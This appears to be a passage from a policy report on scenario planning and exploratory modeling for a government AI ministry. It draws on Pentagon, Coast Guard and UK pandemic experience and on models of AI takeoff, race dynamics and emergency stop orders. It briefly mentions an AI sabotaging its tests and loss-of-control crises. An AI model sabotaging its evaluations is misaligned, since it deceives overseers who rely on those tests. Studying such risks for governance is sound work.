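Governments should also consider who wrote the scenarios. Turnbull argues that Shell used its scenarios to steer Britain toward saving energy and away from nationalizing oil or interfering with the company. Shell's warning was sound, but the remedies it promoted served its own interests. AI developers are in a similar position, since they know the most about their own systems and have much to gain or lose from the rules.

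The embargo came 13 months after the 1972 presentation and convinced Shell's doubters while the company could still adapt. But if AI takes over AI research within a year or two, the event that convinces a skeptical ministry may come too late for it to act.

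## How have scenario exercises served defense and emergency planning?

Armed forces and emergency services have to prepare for rare disasters, as an AI ministry would, and can't learn only from mistakes. They also plan inside large governments, where several departments have to agree on the scenarios. The US Department of Defense ran a joint scenario process for about 15 years, and three detailed assessments examine why it disappointed its leaders.

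### One library of scenarios for the Pentagon

In the 1990s, each military service tested its plans on its own scenarios and tended to find that it needed the forces it already preferred. According to *Defense Strategy* (2019), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, this left Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld with no objective way to choose between options such as more ships and more fighter aircraft. Most force requirements also depended on a single pair of wars, against Iraq and North Korea.

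In 2002, the department created the Analytic Agenda, later renamed Support for Strategic Analysis, to fix both problems. Its founders wanted the services to share data, study a wider range of conflicts and use scenarios that senior leaders had chosen. Michael Fitzsimmons, who took part in the process, tells its history in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (U.S. Army War College, 2019).

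The policy office first described a conflict and its main assumptions. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, wrote a plan for fighting it. The department's cost and program analysts, known as CAPE, then turned the plan into a dataset detailed enough to simulate the whole campaign. The services were supposed to start from this dataset and explore variations.

Officials told GAO that building and approving the dataset for one scenario took one to two years. Over its first decade, the process produced dozens of scenarios and related products, but analysts explored few variations on them. Davis reports that in 2002–03 the policy office wanted to test many versions of each conflict, varying factors such as the enemy's strategy and US warning time. The analysts said this wasn't feasible because officers would have to write a new battle plan for every version, and the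 policy office gave up.

In 2005, the policy office also stopped listing variables and their alternative settings in its scenarios, partly because analysts hadn't been using them. Some participants saw this as conceding defeat, since the point of the process was to deal with uncertainty. The change left mostly a library of separate, very detailed cases. Because this library was quite unlike a scenario matrix, its failures are only indirect evidence about sets built on shared axes.

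### The decision the scenarios were made for

The best test of the process came in 2011, when President Obama asked the department to save $400 billion over ten years and Congress then required slightly more. Leaders had to decide which missions the country could still afford and what forces those missions required. The policy office had recently helped combine the scenarios into three alternative futures, each with several conflicts spread over a decade, to inform this kind of decision.

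Hardly anyone used the official scenarios. The Joint Staff and CAPE, which led the early analysis, relied on current war plans and operations instead, even though both helped run the scenario process. A draft of the new secretary's planning guidance referred to the scenarios, but the final version didn't. When the leaders met for a tabletop wargame that autumn, their staff pieced together a few scenarios from several sources. Fitzsimmons says the official scenarios had "not much" influence on the resulting budget and strategy.

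Many commanders thought the scenarios were speculative, inferior versions of their own war plans. Some leaders wanted to discuss conflicts that weren't in the library. Three futures full of overlapping wars were also too complicated for meetings among a couple of dozen people. The underlying problem was that defense secretaries paid the scenarios too little attention, since they dealt with real operations and war plans all the time but received scenarios for approval only a few times a year.

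The process also lost much of its analytic support in 2011, when CAPE's director, Christine Fox, stopped producing the detailed datasets and disbanded the team that simulated campaigns. Critics mainly complained that the simulations had become too complex for even the modelers to understand fully. Many also believed the services used them to justify programs they already wanted.

### Three explanations for the failure

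Fitzsimmons concludes that the process helped the department develop military capabilities and programs but did little for strategy or the overall size and mix of forces. A team choosing the features of a new aircraft needs a lot of detail and can work with a few fixed assumptions, but a secretary deciding whether to prepare for two wars at once needs to vary the assumptions and doesn't need to know where every unit is. The same products were used for both, and the work on details crowded out the broader analysis.

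Davis, who interviewed more than 30 current and former officials and analysts, came to a similar view. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 9 (excellent), Davis gave the 2011 process a 5 for its expertise and a 3 for supporting high-level analysis. By 2016, after CAPE's withdrawal, the scores had dropped to 4 and 2. These scores are one expert's judgments, but the interviewees agreed that the shared data were valuable and that the process had taught officers about one another's services.

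GAO emphasized incentives more. Officials said the services were reluctant to conduct or share analysis that challenged their existing plans, because it might put their forces at risk. For instance, all four services tended to assume they would be highly ready for war, although rebuilding their readiness would probably take at least four years. Leaders could get useful answers by asking for them. In one analysis, the Air Force found that it could reduce risk if it did not speed up its purchases of F-35 fighters and spent the savings on munitions instead.

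| Assessment | Main problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Davis | Analysts study one detailed version of each conflict | Run simple models over many versions and add detail selectively |
| Fitzsimmons | One process serves two very different kinds of decision | Keep detailed scenarios for programs and write others as needed for strategy |
| GAO | Products are outdated, assumptions go untested and nobody compares the services' options | Update the products, tell the services what to vary and create a way to compare options |

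The department accepted GAO's recommendations but argued that the process was fundamentally sound and had been poorly implemented. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a process that relies on the services to volunteer evidence against their own budgets will probably be implemented badly.

Davis and Fitzsimmons disagree more about what better analysis could achieve. Davis wants to replace the single detailed cases with spanning sets, and thinks the results would be far more useful to leaders. Fitzsimmons doubts that leaders care much about methods, and cites two studies of Robert McNamara, who introduced more centralized analysis to the Pentagon in the 1960s. Both found that McNamara had no more success in bureaucratic battles than the secretaries he was compared with. This is decent evidence that analysis alone doesn't win arguments, but it can also help a secretary avoid choosing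 the wrong side.

### What replaced the process

By September 2018, the library had no detailed dataset for any threat, and the Joint Staff had retired all its joint plans. The services then started their own replacement. Spaeder, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Force Operating Scenarios*, report that planners finished the first new scenario product in six months, compared with 12 to 18 months for a plan under the old process. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the first results from the simulation data weren't available until February 2020, about 13 months after work began.

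The new product was at least easier to revise. It listed gaps in capability and strategy without prescribing official solutions. When the Marine Corps announced major changes to its forces a month after publication, analysts could include the changes without altering the overall campaign. Three retired marines and one serving marine wrote this account, so they had some reason to view the product favorably.

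Only the services and Special Operations Command could vote on the scenarios, while the three offices that had led the old process took part without a vote. Working together should make it harder for one service to choose assumptions that suit it. But all the services benefit from larger budgets, so a vote among them offers little protection against assumptions that favor them all.

The department later restored some central oversight. According to GAO, it created an Analysis Working Group in 2021, which can independently assess any analysis sent to top leaders. A 2022 memo requires analysts to include at least one case based on a common starting point and recommends adding cases that depart from it. They must offer leaders several options and test what happens if a new technology works better or worse than expected. GAO has marked all three of its recommendations as implemented, which confirms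 that the department issued suitable rules but not that its decisions have improved.

### The Coast Guard's Evergreen program

The US Coast Guard has used scenarios since 1998 to think about its long-term missions and strategy. Its program, originally called Long View, became Evergreen in 2003. Staff and outside experts explore several alternative futures in workshops and consider what the country might need from the service in each. Defense Media Network's *Project Evergreen* describes a four-year cycle built around the term of the commandant, the head of the service, who can choose the next set of scenarios.

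This gives the commandant a personal stake in the exercise, which the Pentagon never managed to give a defense secretary. It also lets a commandant leave out awkward futures, although a successor can restore them.

Scoblic studied Evergreen in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* to learn how such a program takes root, survives and influences strategy. Evergreen had lasted 23 years by then, and Scoblic proposed a similar effort for the whole government. Its survival suggests that successive commandants found it worth keeping, or at least not worth cancelling, but is weaker evidence that it changed what they did.

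The evidence that Evergreen influenced decisions is mixed. A profile in *The Business of Government*, which draws on an interview with a program official, credits Evergreen with identifying cybersecurity as a strategic priority, but many organizations reached the same conclusion without it. A 2020 review by a RAND center, cited by the think tank CNAS (2022), found that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning generally had no obvious connection to systematic foresight. The Coast Guard admits that feeding polished strategy statements into the organization failed more often than it succeeded.

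Evergreen may still have affected decisions in ways that no document records. According to MyCG, the service's news site, foresight teaches people "how to think, not what to think." An officer who attended a workshop might handle a cyberattack better ten years later and never mention the workshop. Such influence is plausible but very hard to test. The Coast Guard could make testing easier by recording, in each new strategy, which scenario changed which decision.

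RAND also helps to run such exercises, so it isn't an entirely disinterested critic. Its *Developing New Future Scenarios for the U.S. Coast Guard's Evergreen Strategic Foresight* offers the Evergreen program scenarios about readiness, and *Paratus Futurum* (Ziegler, 2024) describes a strategic game. The program has also turned to narrower subjects. *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) lists new reports on space, Antarctica, the seabed and hostile acts short of war.

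### Twelve terrorist attacks and three other disasters

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios for emergency planners. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Officials used the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, and the emphasis on terrorism skewed the resulting list.

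If planners ranked capabilities by how many of the 15 scenarios call for them, finding out who carried out an attack would look three or four times as important as rehousing people whose homes had collapsed, even in a country where hurricanes are far more common than terrorist attacks. The first would matter in 12 scenarios, while the second might matter in only three or four. This skew mostly affects specialized capabilities, since those that help in almost any disaster, such as emergency medical care, would rank high either way.

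These scenarios were close to disjoint vignettes, and the set overrepresented the danger that worried officials most. Planners could reduce this bias if they weighted each kind of disaster by its likelihood and potential harm.

### A plan for the wrong pandemic

UK planners concentrated on pandemic influenza. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza. Planners assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so the strategy mostly covered how to cope with the sick and the dead.

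That assumption left a large gap in planning. The Inquiry found that planners had paid too little attention to building a system that could expand quickly to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them, and had neglected the economic and social harm the response could cause. The government virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

The planners' worst case for influenza involved hundreds of thousands of deaths, so they hadn't simply been too optimistic. They hadn't considered a severe disease that governments might try to suppress. A scenario matrix could have helped, but only if someone had suggested crossing the disease's severity with a second axis, how far public health measures could slow it. One cell would then have contained a deadly virus that testing and isolation could hold back.

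Officials did rehearse something closer to Covid-19 in 2016, when an exercise called Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. But this suitable vignette did not change the national plan, and the Inquiry found that the government had not learned enough from its exercises. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single "reasonable worst case", and holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

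### Are the scenarios to blame, or the bureaucracy?

Pentagon planners often settled disputes by compromise. Fitzsimmons writes that when people disagreed about whether the Army or the Marines should carry out a mission, planners might give part of it to each. They might also reject a drone swarm as the best way to hit a target because current military doctrine didn't cover it. This kind of consensus would narrow a set of vignettes or the inputs to a model just as easily, so the fault lies mainly with the bureaucracy. Coherent sets are somewhat more vulnerable because departments have to agree on the axes before writing starts, whereas one department can write an unwelcome vignette by itself.

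Scenarios were slow to revise mostly because the simulations needed so much detail. Spaeder and colleagues point out that combat models require exact locations and performance figures, which planners then have to coordinate across the services. This is a problem with large models more than with coherent scenario sets, and it applies to exploratory modeling too. Linking scenarios also adds some work. In the Pentagon's three futures, the conflicts overlapped in time and drew on the same forces, so moving one war by a year could affect the others. Such delays would be a serious problem for an AI ministry, because a dataset that took two years to approve could describe models that companies had already replaced several times.

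Official approval gives people a common starting point, but it also makes the approved assumptions harder to question. The Pentagon's managers insisted that their scenarios were only starting points, but the services fought over the assumptions because they expected later studies not to go beyond them. In the UK, the Inquiry found that advisers lacked enough freedom to dissent, that groupthink often undermined their advice, and that ministers didn't challenge it enough. These problems don't depend on how planners choose their scenarios, and an approved computer model might be even harder to challenge than an approved story.

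The Pentagon's 2022 memo sensibly requires both a common case and cases that depart from it. An AI ministry could do the same by adding its opponents' vignettes to the official scenarios, as long as those vignettes don't need anyone's approval.

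## Can AI strategy be modeled well enough to explore by computer?

An AI ministry that followed Davis's advice to run simple models over many versions of a crisis would first need a model. Researchers have built models of AI progress, AI risk and races between developers. Most produce forecasts, and some also let users change a policy. But no published study appears to have put an AI policy through the full Robust Decision Making cycle of stress-testing, revising and retesting.

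### Models that forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes Tom Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. Both start by estimating how much computing power training AGI would take, using the human brain as a guide. Both also divide AI research into many tasks. As AI automates more of these tasks, research speeds up and software becomes more efficient, so the same chips achieve more and AI can automate further tasks. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. Newer data on computing power and algorithms bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

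The AI Futures Project instead starts its model from measured trends in AI abilities. In the model, AI first takes over coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without their help. The team runs the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates. Data support only some of the inputs, and the team describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

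In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time until AI can replace a company's programmers is

months = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

where D is the doubling time in months, U₀ is today's uplift and U₁ is the uplift at which the company no longer needs its programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were D = 5, U₀ = 2 and U₁ = 20, which give 21 months. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives 15 months. If uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible value, the answer is 44 months.

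These forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but the August version simulates the leading developer's training run, so the team can estimate what would happen if a government cut the available computing power.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival model with fewer parts. METR drew the model's inputs at random from set ranges and plotted 40 of the resulting futures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also ranks its six inputs by how much they contribute to uncertainty about whether AI's improvements to its own software would set off an intelligence explosion. The ranking uses the first-order Sobol index, which is the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned one input exactly. This helps researchers decide what to measure first, but the input that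 matters most to a forecast may make no difference to whether an emergency law works.

### Models of risks and races

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project mapped the hypotheses behind arguments about AI risk and how they depend on one another. Its longer-term plan was to add experts' probabilities, which users could replace with their own, and calculate how the value of a safety strategy changes with the assumptions.

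Researchers use race models to study why developers take risks. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts, Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Both may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they do, but the threat of a future race can also give each firm a reason to hold back now.

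Some models test policies directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) compares policies under three paths of AI growth. In its model, a large investment in detection cuts the risk by 98% if AI's effects are limited but by only 49% if they are disruptive.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built the model closest to what a ministry would need. A leading country races a follower that is six months behind and advances through both its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. The leader's capability, F, runs from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). It grows at the rate

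dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is computing power, x is the share of it that goes into building stronger models, and φ(F) captures how much AI itself speeds up research. Gan sets ε at 1/2, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. The monthly danger of catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term is the danger of using AI of a given capability, and the second is the danger of training stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both.

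| Model | Main result | Policies the user can vary | Search for policy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model and GATE | Dates and speed of automation | Indirectly, through computing power | None found |
| AI Futures Project | Dates of AI milestones | Cuts in computing power | None found |
| METR | Date of 99% automation | Indirectly, through computing power | None found |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | Map of hypotheses, with probabilities planned | Safety strategies (planned) | None found |
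| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | When firms race or hold back | Few | Conditions under which restraint breaks down |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* | Risk of proliferation | Investment in detection | Three growth paths and tests of single inputs |
| Gan | Chance of catastrophe and how long an agreement can last | Pauses, research shares, security, monitoring | Selected alternatives only |

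### Proposals to go further

In 2023, advocates of deep-uncertainty methods argued for applying them to AI. They suggested an agent-based model, a simulation in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules. An algorithm would look for policies that do well in the futures where other policies fail, and analysts would then retest those policies in tens of thousands of futures. The advocates knew of no attempt to do this. One reason may be that writing believable rules for every kind of agent is much harder than running the search.

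In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in June, Drescher (2026) had also found no example. Drescher suggests that a developer use existing software to build a shared model. Think tanks could then adapt the model themselves or with a consultancy's help. It would cover practical details as well as grand strategy. For instance, if China besieged Taiwan, a think tank might have two days to reach the right officials, and would need to have met them already.

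Later work has narrowed this gap but not closed it. In August, Mengesha and colleagues recommended Robust Decision Making for choosing which crisis capabilities to build, but did their own pilot by hand. Gan's model followed in November. An earlier paper, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), does search for good sets of AI policies, with an algorithm that repeatedly recombines the best ones. But it scores them partly by how much harm lay people think they would prevent, so it can't show when a policy that people believe in would fail.

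### Putting a stop order into Gan's model

Gan's published results are enough for a small test of robustness because they cover two assumptions about when the danger ends. Either the first country to reach F = 1 can shut down the other's dangerous program, or both programs run to completion. The table gives the global chance of catastrophe for five of Gan's policies, with regret in percentage points.

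| Leader's policy | First arrival ends the danger | Both programs finish | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% | 51 |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | **29%** | 94% | 27 |
| Spend 5% of computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% | **19** |
| Spend 0.85% on capability research and 25% on safety | 67% | **67%** | 38 |
| Cap the monthly risk | 97% | 99% | 68 |

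The pause has the best average, the 0.85% policy has the best worst case, and the 5% policy has the smallest maximum regret. A ministry that used only the first assumption would choose the pause without learning that this choice depends on what happens after someone wins the race. The follower always needs at least 4.5 months to catch up under the 5% policy, but that margin can fall to zero under the other two.

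To test the emergency powers, an analyst would add a stop order that takes effect some time after AI passes the halfway mark, F = 0.5. The analyst would vary this delay along with the length of the takeoff, the danger at full speed, the follower's lag, how quickly ideas spread and how much safety research helps. The analyst would count the law as failing if a catastrophe is more likely than not before the order takes effect.

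The next table varies only the first three of these and ignores the follower. At full speed, Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The other two columns keep the same equations but double the length of the takeoff or reduce the danger to 25%.

| Delay after the halfway mark | 18 months, 75% danger | 36 months, 75% danger | 18 months, 25% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
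| None | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| 1 month | 39% | 35% | 10% |
| 2 months | 53% | 44% | 15% |
| 3 months | 75% | 55% | 25% |

The law fails if the delay is longer than about eight weeks in the 18-month takeoff or eleven weeks in the 36-month one. It never fails by this standard if the danger is 25%. The delay matters so much because, in the shorter takeoff, AI takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only three more to finish, and three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months. A legislator could use this result to put a deadline in the law.

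The exact number of weeks is not very reliable, because the model leaves out a lot. The ministry would have to notice the halfway mark when it happens, and if it noticed a month late, it would have less than four weeks to act. The equations also leave out the possibility that a judge suspends the order, a company moves its work abroad or an AI sabotages its tests. Some danger remains after the order, since the existing AI is still in use. A takeoff happens in every run, so someone arguing against the law would need a different model to show the downsides of emergency powers that sit unused for 20 years or that a government abuses.

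### Can a model of something this uncertain be useful?

Researchers don't agree on the right equations. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because the team changed how it modeled automated research, with new evidence having a smaller effect. This disagreement over equations is a serious problem for a forecaster, who has to give one answer, but it matters less to an exploratory modeler, who can test a law in several rival models.

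These rival models share parts, so if all three favored the same law, that would be weaker evidence than three independent results. METR's model approximates the AI Futures Project's path for computing power after 2030. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75% danger and the follower's six-month lag from a worked example by the same team, and presents them as illustrations, not estimates.

Drescher recognizes this risk in the proposal for a shared model. If three think tanks each have an independent 20% chance of overlooking a weakness, all three will overlook it only 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on one model that hides the weakness, they will all overlook it. Drescher thinks the benefits outweigh this risk and suggests that think tanks coordinate. Coordination would help most if they agreed to build different models, though they would lose some of the savings from sharing one.

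Companies and governments also respond to policies, and their responses can reverse a policy's effect. In Gan's model, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no rival. When a follower is racing the leader, the same cap raises the chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up.

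Even here, Gan's follower sticks to a fixed path. Real rivals might copy the leader's restraint or become more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. Analysts could treat each kind of response as another uncertain input and test the law against all of them. Games often have more than one stable outcome, and in Gan's game, both countries may race even when an agreement could work. Analysts can test both outcomes, but a real company may think of a response that nobody put in the model.

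The hardest problem is that a takeoff has no precedent. Robalino and Lempert could discard futures that didn't reproduce fifty years of economic history, but no record exists of how often advanced AI causes catastrophes. Gan's results depend heavily on the assumed danger level. In the main example, two countries can sustain a pause agreement until month 18.9. At the 75% danger used in the rest of the paper, they can sustain it only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At 25%, they can sustain it only until month 0.1, because they gain too little from cooperating to justify monitoring. Running the model thousands of times would show how the outcome varies with the danger level, but not which level is right.

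Recent data can still rule out some futures. Analysts who accept METR's findings about Anthropic, for example, could discard runs in which AI isn't yet speeding up research. They can also ask narrower questions, such as how long a stop order takes. That depends on hiring, court rules and notice periods, all of which governments have experience with from regulating other industries. Existing models seem good enough to show that a particular deadline would be too slow under many assumptions, but they aren't good enough for choosing an entire AI strategy, because the answer would depend mostly on guessed numbers.

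### Language models as modelers and experts

Building several models takes time, and AI can now do part of the work. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the paper, then checked all of the output.

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested a more systematic approach with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant. A researcher describes a problem in ordinary language. The language model then lists the uncertainties, policies and goals, and adds the perspectives of other people involved. It combines everything into one model, written in code that works with exploratory modeling software. They ran this process four times on each version of two problems, the polluted-lake problem that McPhail and colleagues used and an electricity market.

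ChatGPT usually needed only a few corrections, but some of its mistakes were easy to miss. In one run of the lake problem, it misread a parameter, used the wrong formula for natural pollution and miscalculated the pollution level beyond which the lake can't recover. Code with such mistakes can run without crashing and still give wrong results. Pei and colleagues found them through a series of tests and also compared the finished program with a published version of the lake model. AI strategy has no published model to compare with. Even if tests confirmed that the code matched its description, the description could still be wrong about the world.

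Simulated experts are harder to validate. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, one language model plays five experts who argue about Germany's energy transition and agree on 15 factors and how they affect one another. It then plays ten stakeholders who choose one path from the results. The paper provides more than 250,000 words of transcripts so readers can audit each decision, and estimates that the method could produce new scenarios in days instead of months.

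A transcript shows how the panel reached its answer, but not whether the answer is right or whether human experts would have agreed. The paper reports no comparison with a human panel. All five experts come from one language model, so they may share its blind spots even when they disagree. The paper mentions using a different AI model for each expert, which might help a little. For now, such a panel is best used to suggest factors the analysts forgot, because the analysts can check each suggestion themselves.

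*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into a simple AI race game and first tested whether they understood it. A model could recall the rules well and still do poorly at tracking the state of the game and calculating expected payoffs. Without this check, researchers who use AI systems to play companies or governments might mistake such errors for strategic choices.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a better form of validation. Its system, PolicyCast, draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. It gives language models only evidence from before each decision, then scores their predictions of whether the policy passed, who mattered and who gained or lost. The models may still have read about some outcomes during training, so policies decided after their training data ends would make a fairer test. A ministry could use a system that passed this test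 to estimate whether an emergency law would get through the legislature. The same method can't test predictions of whether the law would then stop a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to score them against.

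## Can the methods be combined and kept up to date?

A computer model can produce thousands of futures, but a legislative committee can discuss perhaps half a dozen in an afternoon, so analysts have to choose which ones to present. The futures that differ most from one another may not put the policy under serious strain, while the worst failures may be several versions of the same disaster. Carlsen and colleagues therefore combined the two criteria in one optimization method. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, reviewed 13 articles on new scenario techniques and found that this was the only one to do so.

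### Choosing a few futures from thousands

Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, used a two-step version of the procedure. Analysts first discard the model runs that turn out well. Among the runs that remain, they look for the small set with the highest diversity score:

D = (1 − w) × smallest distance between any two futures + w × average distance

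The first term penalizes near-copies, the second rewards overall spread, and w sets the balance between them. Eker and Kwakkel measured the distance between futures by outcomes instead of inputs, so two futures count as different if they turn out badly in different ways.

Eker and Kwakkel tried this on the polluted-lake problem. They started with 2,500 runs and kept the 206 in which all four outcomes, such as pollution and income, were in the worse half of their range. A computer then compared nearly 73 million possible sets of four to choose one. They searched for good pollution plans in each of the four chosen futures and tested those plans in 1,000 others. This gave them a wider choice of trade-offs than searching in a single standard future, but four futures picked at random did about as well. They made only one random draw in one simple model, so the result is weak evidence against careful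 selection, but it is a reason not to expect too much from careful selection.

The first step can matter more than the second. In the invented example with 16 futures, at least one of the ministry's three policies fails in seven of them. Only one set of four from those seven has every pair differing in at least two factors:

| Future | Policies that fail |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, closed models, no cooperation, no warning | Waiting |
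| Fast takeoff, open models, cooperation, no warning | Waiting and response capability |
| Slow takeoff, open models, no cooperation, no warning | Licensing |
| Fast takeoff, open models, no cooperation, warning | Licensing |

This set includes a failure of response capability. When the team chose from all 16 futures, only half of the equally spread-out sets included one. But the team has to test every future before it can discard the successes, so the method helps people understand failures they have already found with the model. The set also makes the policies look worse than they are, because waiting and licensing each fail in half of these futures but in only a quarter of all 16.

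Carlsen and colleagues applied their method to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. They introduced the selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the choice of scenarios, and concluded that the method can be systematic and transparent. Transparency makes the choice easier to challenge, but the study doesn't show that the method led to better infrastructure.

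Analysts still have to decide what matters most. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, describes how a study of African infrastructure cut 121 climate projections to six. The analysts wanted extreme rainfall in each basin, extremes in several basins at once, one projection near the average and a good number from newer climate models. No set met all these goals, so they left out low-emissions scenarios to keep futures with extremes in many basins at once.

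### Rating capabilities against AI crises

Planners can also combine methods without a simulation. In their pilot on AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues combined declared axes, narrative scenarios and several decision rules. They chose different axes for each type of crisis:

| Type of crisis | Three yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
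| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does that person have the authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI-enabled biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Does that person have the authority? Do only a few people have the AI? |
| AI-enabled cyber threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few people have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

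Eight combinations for each type would make 32 scenarios, but the paper describes its full matrix as having 28 and elsewhere compares 29 with the UK government's scenarios. It doesn't explain either number. The team took its scenarios from published sources, so it may have found none for some combinations. If so, those combinations deserve attention, because they could be crises that nobody has thought through.

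Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing deployed models. Raters divide a scenario into points in time and find the first point at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They then answer yes or no on whether the crisis calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.

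A decision rule turns these answers into a ranking by counting the share of scenarios in which a capability qualifies.

| Rule | When a capability qualifies |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly, and nothing else could replace it |
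| Worst case | It meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Coordination led most of the rankings but not the "decisive only" ranking. In that one, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely ends one by itself.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this pattern holds up, a government could start preparing before it settles how much risk to accept. That would be useful, but the rules agree partly because their definitions overlap. All five require at least partial effectiveness, and "decisive only" and "do no harm" are stricter versions of "no regret". The one rule that required more effectiveness produced a different winner.

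The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much between crises of the same type as between types. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. The scenario "Winning the AGI Race" needed none, which could mean that the list lacks something or that a rapid response couldn't solve the problem. Mengesha and colleagues take the variation as a sign that the axes matter more for planning than the threat labels. But with so few ratings, inconsistent scoring could explain some of the variation.

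The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could provide without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Existing health and cybersecurity agencies presumably account for some of the difference.

These numbers are as tentative as the rankings, since they come from only 13 of 65 capabilities. To complete the matrix, one rater would have to judge 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, with up to five answers for each pair, or as many as 9,100 answers in total. The team tried having language models do some of the rating, but says someone must first check such ratings against expert judgment.

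The pilot also shows a low-effort way to combine narrow scenarios with a coherent set. The team checked whether each of its crises could happen in each of the UK government's five futures for 2030. Every crisis was possible in at least two of them, so officials who accept those futures can't easily dismiss any crisis as far-fetched. But most of the crises assumed rapid progress, and the great majority could not happen in "Slow Burn". A ministry that prepared only for these crises would learn little about the problems of a slower future.

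### Acting now and preparing the next move

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately limited the pilot to what a government should be able to do, and left open when it should pay for each capability. Adaptive planning deals with timing. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) start by defining success and listing possible actions. They then estimate each action's "sell-by date", the point at which it would no longer meet the goal. That date differs between scenarios, and a rough range, such as 40 to 60 years, is enough.

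The planners join actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops working. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with transfer stations where the government can switch actions. In an invented example, current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Actions A and D would meet the targets for a century in every scenario, and C would do so in all but one. B would meet them for only about five more years. Choosing C could be sensible if it is cheap and the government could still switch to A or D.

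The finished plan lists immediate actions, steps to take now to keep later options open, and signposts to watch. Each signpost has a trigger, the value at which planners act. For example, a flood agency might watch the sea level and start designing a new barrier once it has risen 20 centimeters.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They estimated that current policy would work for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add another ten. But dealing with floods could rule out some of the options for droughts. If the government installs huge pumps and keeps the lake at its present level, it can no longer raise the lake to store more water. An AI ministry could make a similar mistake by signing a treaty that prevents it from inspecting foreign-owned data centers later.

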